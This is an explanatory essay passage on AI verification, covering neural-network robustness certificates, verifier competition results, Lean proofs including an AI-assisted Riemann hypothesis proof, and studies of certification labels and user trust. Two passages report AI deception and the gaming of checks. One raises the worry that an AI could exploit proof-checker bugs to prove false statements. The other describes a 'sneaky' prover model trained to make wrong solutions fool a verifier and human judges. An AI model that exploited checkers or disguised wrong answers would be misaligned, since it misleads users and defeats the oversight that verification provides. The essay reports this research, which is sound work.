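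Smoothing works with almost any network, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network's own answer. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes, but it also makes the image harder to classify, which tends to make the votes less decisive. Nobody can know pA exactly, but if 688 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99.

### Proof, statistical guarantee and test

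The small network with e = 0.2 shows how these kinds of evidence differ. The network assigns label B to inputs in one corner of the region, covering 1/64 of its area. Someone who tests 20 random points has a 73% chance of seeing only label A and missing the problem. Interval analysis cannot miss it, because the range it computes includes every possible score.

Random tests can support a statistical guarantee. If 688 random points from a region all pass, we can be 99.9% confident that less than 1% of the region fails. That might reassure a user who worries about random disturbances, but an attacker needs only one failing point. Smoothing offers a stronger guarantee because its conclusion covers every point within the radius, and chance affects only the estimate of the votes. Other statistical guarantees concern how often a set of suggested labels contains the right one.

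Users cannot always tell from a tool's output what kind of evidence supports it. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses sampling to look for a network's most extreme outputs, and it can report that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds violate that property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Eleven teams submitted verifiers to the 2026 competition, compared with the eight reported in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' (2025) *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised CROWN bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its success varied across problem sets, as five of them show.

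| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

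Results on the aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first posed these verification problems, solution times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The difficulty of a verification problem depends on more than the network's size. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so the verifier has a small region to cover. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The designers of that problem set also removed the images that a simple method could already certify. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the organisers accept a reported proof unless some tool produces a counterexample, and the designers had also removed images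 on which attacks succeeded, so the competition was unlikely to expose a mistaken proof.

Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for some of the best such networks. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both correctly labelled and robust to changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5% for a network trained for that purpose. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of images, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

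Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds. They split the weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

Verifiers still cannot handle most language models whole, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify parts of them one layer at a time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified the next word predicted by the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They believe this is the first such result reported for a model of that size. But the certificate depends partly on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so it is weaker than a full proof. A language model turns each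 token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The regions that Zhang and colleagues tested reach only about 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the certificate covers no other text.

No verifier can certify that a network is robust across a region where it actually fails, and a wider region might often contain such failures. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word 21% of the time.

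### Errors in the verifier

A proof can be wrong if the software that produces it has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a problem set designed to catch faulty verifiers, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, did so 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

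One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for a verifier called Marabou. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs from every entrant.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of each step, so a network in use can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary between two labels may appear or disappear depending on how the software rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for verifiers that analyse the network's actual code, including its rounding.

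### A robust label can be wrong

A network that labels every photograph "harmless" is perfectly robust, because no change to a photograph can alter its answer, but it misses every melanoma. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about smoothing, using a classifier that gives one label 75% of the votes whatever the input. If σ were 0.5 and the other 25% went to the runner-up, every input would get a certified radius of 0.34.

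Researchers can avoid this problem on test images because they know the right labels and can count only the images whose predicted labels are both robust and right. The dermatologist has no such label for a new patient. If the network calls the patient's melanoma harmless, a verifier may well prove that it would also call every nearly identical photograph harmless. The wrong label may also be robust if an attacker has already altered the photograph. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the certificate supports trust that small changes won't affect the label, which is a different contract from the label being right.

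Accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Two of the three traffic sign networks in the competition classified more than 95% of German test images correctly, but verifiers found counterexamples for most of the problems and proved robustness in none.

Each proof of local robustness also covers only one input. A hospital that read "certified robust on 66% of test images" would have no proof about the next patient's photograph unless it ran the verifier on that photograph. Even then, the certificate would cover only the changes someone had specified. In one set of problems from the competition, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The best verifiers proved 93 of these 100 properties, but a robot's camera moves much further than that in ordinary use. For the dermatologist, a different camera, worse lighting or a disease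 missing from the training data would fall outside the certified region.

Another set, on text, shows how much the choice of region matters. Its designers took sentences such as medical questions, generated paraphrases of each one, converted every sentence into a list of 30 numbers and drew a box around each original and its paraphrases. The verifier had to prove that a small network gives everything in a box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, or the language model that converted the sentences into numbers. A counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence.

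### Do certificates make networks more secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that research on certified robustness does not yet serve real security and may even harm it. One of their reasons is that a certificate cannot show whether an input has already been attacked. They also point out that attackers can make changes that the certificate does not measure, such as rotating the image, or can corrupt the training data instead. An attacker who can see the certificates can even use them to rule out places to look for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted people.

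Cullen and colleagues worry most that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other precautions, so that certificates become "security theater". They support this prediction about people's behaviour with argument and a comparison with privacy guarantees, not an experiment on users.

A partial defence is better than none, and a certificate removes a whole family of attacks, whereas older defences removed one attack. Researchers can also reasonably say that their methods are at an early stage and meant for technical users, who can read the conditions. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security, but reply that technical users also need to understand the limits, and that managers and customers will hear about the guarantee without its conditions.

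The objections apply most to image classifiers, where robustness is used as a substitute for correctness because nobody can define correctness. They apply less where the inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can state what they need. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and their properties cover whole ranges of situations instead of the surroundings of one example. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, with properties such as a required range of predictions for a given range of sensor readings. Verifiers settled all 62 of those problems and showed that 17 of the properties were false, which is useful to know before the network goes into an aircraft. Such tools are also reaching ordinary engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark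 for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) shows engineers how to run the competition's winner on the ACAS Xu networks.

Even these proofs depend on how well the mathematics describes the world. In another set of 80 problems, the verifier has to prove that a network controlling a small drone will keep it stable. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But those proofs represent the drone with a second neural network, which the designers trained to approximate how a real drone moves.

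## Outputs that come with their own proof

Suppose someone asks a network for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, and it outputs 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right, without knowing how the network works or how often it makes mistakes. The verifiers that compete at VNN-COMP prove facts about a network, whereas checking an answer doesn't involve the network, so the user has to trust only the checker and the statement it checks.

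Most answers are harder to check than a multiplication, but many answers in mathematics and programming can come with a formal proof, which a computer can check no matter how long it is.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software for this is called a proof assistant. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians.

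In Lean, a proof is a piece of data that has to fit its statement. "6 is even" means that 6 = 2k for some whole number k, so a proof consists of the number 3 and a calculation that 6 = 2 × 3. If someone supplies 4 instead, the check fails. A proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" is a recipe that turns any proof that n is even into a proof that n² is even. It takes the k for which n = 2k and returns 2k², because n² = (2k)² = 2 × 2k². A long proof joins many such pieces, and each must have exactly the form that the next one requires.

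A small program called the kernel checks that the parts of a proof fit together. Everything else, including the tools that help people write proofs and any AI that writes them, only produces candidates for the kernel to accept or reject, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. If a network's first 99 attempts fail and the kernel accepts the hundredth, that proof is as good as one by a careful mathematician.

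Proofs can also cite earlier results from Mathlib, a shared library which Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Formal proofs used to be slow to write. Hales recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

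### What the user still has to trust

The kernel checks that a proof fits its formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard's post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be 0, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a faulty definition makes a theorem trivially true, the kernel will accept a trivial proof of it.

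An expert can spot the zero in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

People can also misjudge which claim a proof supports. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a related problem that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found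 in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the successful check was not evidence for the written argument.

The user also has to accept the axioms, which Lean takes as true without proof. The three standard ones are a version of the axiom of choice and two rules about when things count as equal. An author could add a fourth that assumes the conclusion, so anyone checking a proof should list the axioms it uses.

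The last item is the kernel itself, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that people found very few such bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some users then worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more worried, and writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that until developers fix these problems, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use them to prove something false.

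One defence against bugs in a proof checker is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner built a stronger defence, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That proof is relative to set theory, which a user of con-leche still has to accept.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 here.

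On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. He said at first that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages.

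The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that Buzzard had published on 12 November.

| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
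| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including con-leche and a second checker with its own correctness proof |

The first answer benefited from a formal statement of the hypothesis that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to a proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

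On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Its theorem statements are identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again. Rubinstein ran the new proof through six kernels, and all of them accepted it within five hours.

A shorter proof is easier for outsiders to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. If only a proof's producer has the computing power to check it, everyone else has to trust the producer.

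### What mathematicians gained and what they still wanted

Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that the proof confirms all these results at once. Nobody has to understand the proof's 17 million lines for this to hold. Yates adds that checking an important proof usually takes months, but checking this one took a day.

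On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had.

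But a certificate doesn't show why the theorem holds. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put this theorem last. In a lecture that McBurnett cites, Tao urged mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

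De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. A traditional proof lets a mathematician confirm, at least in principle, that a theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. Lean partly preserves this independence, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But a mathematician who repeated it would still be relying on the software, and would have no new ideas to use on the next problem.

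Work on extracting those ideas began immediately. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

### A true theorem can be a narrow one

A proof can cover only the part of a goal that someone has made precise. Mathematicians know exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must show, but users of software usually want something vaguer, such as a safe program.

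In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Earlier work of this kind took a lot of labor. The proof for one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

One of the new results is a proof that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and that the input is no larger than a set size. The proof covers every input up to that size, which no amount of testing could do. It does not show that the library computes the right result. A developer who read only "formally verified" would not know about these limits.

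### Networks that learn to prove their answers

Claude writes proofs for a checker that already existed. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, ask how to train a network to do this routinely, so that it gives an answer and then convinces a verification program that the answer is right. The program must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every right answer, there is a proof that the program will accept.
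- **Soundness:** for a wrong answer, no proof will persuade the program, except with some very small probability.

Their main example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 30 and 42 it is 6. The network outputs 6 together with the numbers 3 and −2, and the program checks that 6 divides both inputs and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the network had answered 3, no pair of numbers would have passed the check.

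Accuracy figures describe a network's average performance and don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Soundness applies to every answer, even from a badly trained or malicious network. Training affects only how often the network produces an acceptable proof. When Amit and colleagues trained a small network to imitate accepted proofs, it proved its answer about 60% of the time. The rate rose above 95% when the training examples also showed the intermediate steps for finding the two extra numbers. A rejected proof doesn't mean the answer is wrong, because the network may have found the right divisor but failed to prove it.

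The method works only where someone can write a sound verification program. For many tasks, the best available checker is a person or another network.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions and repeated the process for several rounds.

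As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and human judges with limited time also grew more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. When a model was rewarded only for right answers, its solutions became harder for people to check, but it gained about twice as much accuracy as the helpful prover.

Human judges also became worse at catching errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. The training had taught the model to make wrong solutions look right, and a user cannot see which role produced the text she is reading. Soundness in this game depends on the verifier's learned skill and has not been proven, so a better deceiver may fool the verifier. The verifier also only reads finished solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, studied versions in which the verifier can exchange messages with one or more provers, and tried them on tasks that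 included checking code.

### Answers that nobody can prove

A network cannot prove from a photograph that a mole is a melanoma, however good networks become at writing proofs. A proof derives a conclusion from premises, and the photograph does not provide enough of them. Two moles can look the same when only one is cancerous, which is why doctors take biopsies. A network could prove that it had done its arithmetic correctly, but this would not prove that its prediction was right.

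Parts of the decision may still be checkable. If a guideline requires a referral for any mole that scores at least three points for features such as an irregular outline, a computer can check that the points add up and that the total requires a referral. Someone still has to judge whether the outline is irregular.

Judgements of quality don't even provide a precise statement to prove. Competent readers can disagree about whether an essay is well argued or a summary is fair, and any formal definition would replace the question with a narrower one, such as whether every name in the summary appears in the original. What mathematicians still want from Alpöge's proof is also a matter of judgement. Lean can confirm that a shorter version proves the same theorem, but only mathematicians can decide whether that version explains why the theorem is true.

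## What certificates and labels do to users' trust

Someone with a large enough computer can recheck a Lean proof, but a job applicant or a bank customer will not read an audit report, let alone a proof. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* that a mathematical proof about a network is as opaque to most people as the network itself. These users see at most a certification label, a seal or mark showing that somebody has certified the system. How certification affects their trust therefore depends on how they react to the label.

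### How a label works as a signal

The developer of an AI system knows more about it than its users do. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that users often cannot check a system's quality before or even after using it. Economists call a market with this problem a "market for lemons", after American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality, which gives sellers little reason to offer anything better.

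According to signalling theory, a seller can show that its product is good by doing something that a seller of a bad product would not find worth doing. Suppose a label brings a developer €100,000 in extra sales. The developer of a good network can pass the assessment for €20,000, while the developer of a bad one would first have to spend €150,000 on repairs. Only the good network's developer will apply, so buyers can infer quality from the label even if they know nothing about the assessment. If a lax assessor would pass the bad network for €50,000, both developers will apply, and buyers can no longer use the label to distinguish the networks.

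Tausch and colleagues expect formal verification to resist misuse better than other signals because it takes so much time and computing power. But the protection comes from the verifier's soundness. A rich developer of a bad network could afford the computation, but a sound verifier still wouldn't prove a false property. Customers, however, see a picture of a seal, which anyone can copy, so somebody has to police the seal's use even when it is backed by a proof.

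According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, people either weigh an argument carefully or rely on quick cues such as the speaker's reputation. A label gives them a convenient cue, but people who rely on it may never find out what the assessor tested.

### Who certifies AI now

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A system that passes carries the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and university admissions, the developer assesses its own system. Outside organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need their approval under other laws. These duties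 were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products.

Know Center's *What is the “Trustworthy AI – by Know Center” Seal of Quality?* describes a private seal for AI tools, services, systems and models, which the European research centre assesses against its own guideline. A company that passes gets a certificate, the seal and a web page with an identification number.

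No official label is accepted internationally, so researchers have mostly invented labels for their experiments. This affects how far their results apply to real labels. A participant who reads that a panel of experts has approved a hiring system is reacting to an independent assessment, whereas the CE mark on a real hiring system would usually be based on the developer's own assessment.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

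Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss census. The survey described high-stakes and low-stakes decisions made by an AI. Labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use the AI in both cases, with a larger increase when the stakes were high. In the interviews, people thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but found it harder to see how a label could settle whether the AI performs well.

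de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, borrowed these situations for three experiments. In the first, 128 people, recruited through social media and living mostly in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Half of them saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant. They rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than the others did, and its goodwill and integrity 0.84 points higher. Their intention to use such systems was 1.10 points higher.

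The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI. The plain label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the longer one by 2.63. De Almeida and colleagues take this as evidence against the common advice to keep labels short. However, they did not check whether participants had read or understood the guidelines, so the longer label may have raised trust more simply because it looked more official.

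The third experiment used a better sample, 846 people who roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The longer label again raised trust in competence, from 4.27 to 5.06, but this was less than a third of the gain it produced in the second experiment. Participants without a label also read that their system "has not received a certification label", which if anything should have widened the gap. The effect on the general public is therefore probably real but much smaller than the earlier samples suggested. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, De Almeida and colleagues found no sign that stakes mattered, as the label worked about as well for an AI that recommends music as for one that screens job applicants.

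*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a traffic-light label with three levels, whereas a certification label of this kind can only be present or absent. One hundred people in Germany and Austria rated 16 invented products, half smart fridges and half voice assistants. Some products had a green, yellow or red light to show how well they met the European guidelines, and others had no label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with each step from red to green, and participants would pay more for a product with a better light. Advertising slogans had no effect, with or without a label.

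Since a red light reduced trust, a graded label can correct both too much trust and too little. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted products with a green light more, and those with a red light less, than other participants did. But Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random to fictional products. The results show that people follow such a label, but whether their trust would be warranted depends on whether real assessors give green lights to the right products.

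### Experiments in which they did not

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, although they did increase it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted formal verification for AI systems, even though they understood seals for this kind of verification least.

In a follow-up study, Tausch and colleagues directly compared certification with formal verification. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an online bank's advisor should invest. One group got an automated advisor, FinBot, with no information about its quality. Another learned that TÜV, an organisation well known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot's processes. A third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked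 correctly. The fourth group got a human advisor with a professional certificate.

| | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, formally verified | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived dependability (1–7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Felt understanding of the advisor (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
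| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the sums invested differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot. The small differences in trust were the opposite of what was expected, with the verified version trusted least. Tausch and colleagues still see a hint of an effect in the median investment of €65,000 with the verified FinBot, and they speculate that seals may influence behaviour without people noticing.

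That reading needs caution because individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,000, so a gap of about €4,300 between the means of two groups this size could easily arise by chance. The difference in medians looks more impressive partly because people like round numbers. Many chose €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people switching from one to the other can shift the median a long way. Seventeen people gave the verified FinBot everything, compared with 12 for the version without information, but ten gave it nothing, compared with seven. Researchers need to establish that a seal affects behaviour before asking why it would do so without affecting trust. Tausch and colleagues plan a new experiment with incentives and a fuller explanation of verification.

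### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain why de Almeida's and Tausch's experiments conflict. In de Almeida and colleagues' British sample, the label raised trust in competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which would be about 0.6 points on Tausch and colleagues' scale. An effect that large would almost certainly have shown up in Tausch and colleagues' data, which are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 0.1 points from verification.

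Another possible explanation is the "trust tipping point", a term Adam and colleagues introduced in a 2020 study of website seals. They found that a seal helps a site that people distrust but adds nothing once trust has passed a certain level. This may well hold for some systems, but it does not explain the difference between these two experiments, because average trust without a label was a little above the middle of the scale in both.

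The choice of issuer doesn't explain the difference either. De Almeida and colleagues' label worked even though they described its issuer only as a foundation that specialises in assessing AI. The label from TÜV, a famous issuer, had no effect on trust. Wischnewski and colleagues' finding may still hold within a single experiment, where some people trust the issuer more than others do. It may also partly reflect a general disposition, since people who trust institutions may be more willing to trust what those institutions approve.

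The wording of the labels is a more promising explanation. De Almeida's participants read that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and then rated how trustworthy it was. Someone who accepted the description would give a high rating. Tausch's participants read descriptions with caveats. The text about certification ended with "However, this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly," and the text about verification included the caveat that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. If such caveats cancel a label's effect, labels elsewhere may increase trust partly because they leave out the caveats. This is a conjecture, since neither team tested a caveat on its own.

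The effect of a certificate or label on trust may also depend on what users worry about. A job applicant wants fair treatment and careful handling of personal data, the kinds of concern that Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees thought a label could address. An investor wants a good return, and a proof cannot establish that a portfolio will make money, though it might establish that FinBot never recommends a risky one to a cautious client.

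A weakness of all these experiments is that they measured hypothetical choices in which participants could not lose anything. De Almeida's participants stated an intention to use systems that did not exist, and Tausch's invested imaginary money. Tausch and colleagues found that trust explained about a quarter of the variation in investment, a closer link than many behavioural studies find, but participants reported both in the same questionnaire. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as requiring a perceived risk, so these participants may have reported something closer to an opinion about the label.

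A label can affect how much users rely on a system overall, but it can't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones, because it applies to the whole system and looks the same beside both. A dermatologist who sees a seal on her screen may follow the network more often, but the seal won't help her recognise a lesion the network has misjudged.

### Products without a label

Labelling some products can lower people's trust in those without labels. In de Almeida and colleagues' British experiment, each participant rated two systems in turn. One group saw a label on the first system only, and the other saw no labels. The group that had seen a label trusted the competence of the unlabelled second system less (3.92 compared with 4.21) and was less inclined to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). The two groups' trust in its goodwill and integrity did not differ reliably.

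In Pfeuffer's study, by contrast, participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light, even though labelled and unlabelled products were mixed together. Pfeuffer concludes that people assume middling trustworthiness when they have no information. The results may differ because of what participants were told. De Almeida and colleagues explicitly told participants that the second system had no certificate, which suggests that it could have had one, whereas Pfeuffer's unlabelled products just had no light.

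How much a missing label should count against a system depends on how many developers apply for one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 systems are good, and assessors pass 90% of the good systems they examine and 30% of the bad ones.

| | Labelled: good / bad | Chance that a labelled system is good | Unlabelled: good / bad | Chance that an unlabelled system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer applies | 540 / 120 | 82% | 60 / 280 | 18% |
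| One in five applies, good and bad alike | 108 / 24 | 82% | 492 / 376 | 57% |

A label is equally informative about the systems that carry it whether every developer applies for one or only a few do. A missing label is strong evidence against a system when every developer applies, but says almost nothing about its quality when few do. Voluntary labels for AI are still rare, so a user who sees one and then marks down every system without it is likely to reject some good ones. De Almeida and colleagues warn that this problem will get worse if certification is slow or if some developers have better access to it than others.

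Pfeuffer argues for making graded labels compulsory, which would remove the ambiguity of a missing label. Deciding which networks get a green label is harder. Pfeuffer gave participants no thresholds, on the grounds that objective ones do not yet exist, and did not specify how the seven guidelines combine into a single colour. Any such combination can hide a serious weakness. A network that assesses skin photographs might get a yellow label if it has excellent privacy but poor accuracy, or if it is accurate but leaks patients' photographs.

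### Reading more into a seal than it covers

Researchers saw this problem in the early days of online shopping. Tausch and colleagues recount a 1999 study in which Houston and Taylor examined WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to websites with sound business and security practices. Consumers who saw the seal expected better products. Houston and Taylor used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the seal covered and what people thought it covered. In 2012, Kirlappos and colleagues likewise found that internet users misinterpreted such seals and relied on them too much.

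The gap could easily be wider for AI, because the words on its labels have both technical and everyday meanings. A patient who reads "mathematically proven robust" will probably think of a network that seldom makes mistakes, not one whose classifications stay the same when a photograph is changed very slightly. Even "correct functioning", the phrase in Tausch and colleagues' description of the verified FinBot, can mean that the program does what its specification requires or that its advice turns out well.

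One of their results suggests that people may not notice the gap. Participants with the verified FinBot agreed more strongly that they knew how their advisor worked, what it was for and what its limits were (an average of 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for those without any information). Quality assurance had no other significant effect on the ratings before the outcome of the investment. Tausch and colleagues welcome this result as a sign of a clearer mental model of the system. But the scale measures how well people think they understand, and nobody tested whether they were right. Participants had read that a proof existed, but almost nothing about how FinBot chooses investments. Some may have learned what they could rely on the advisor to do, while others may have felt they understood it only because the description was reassuring.

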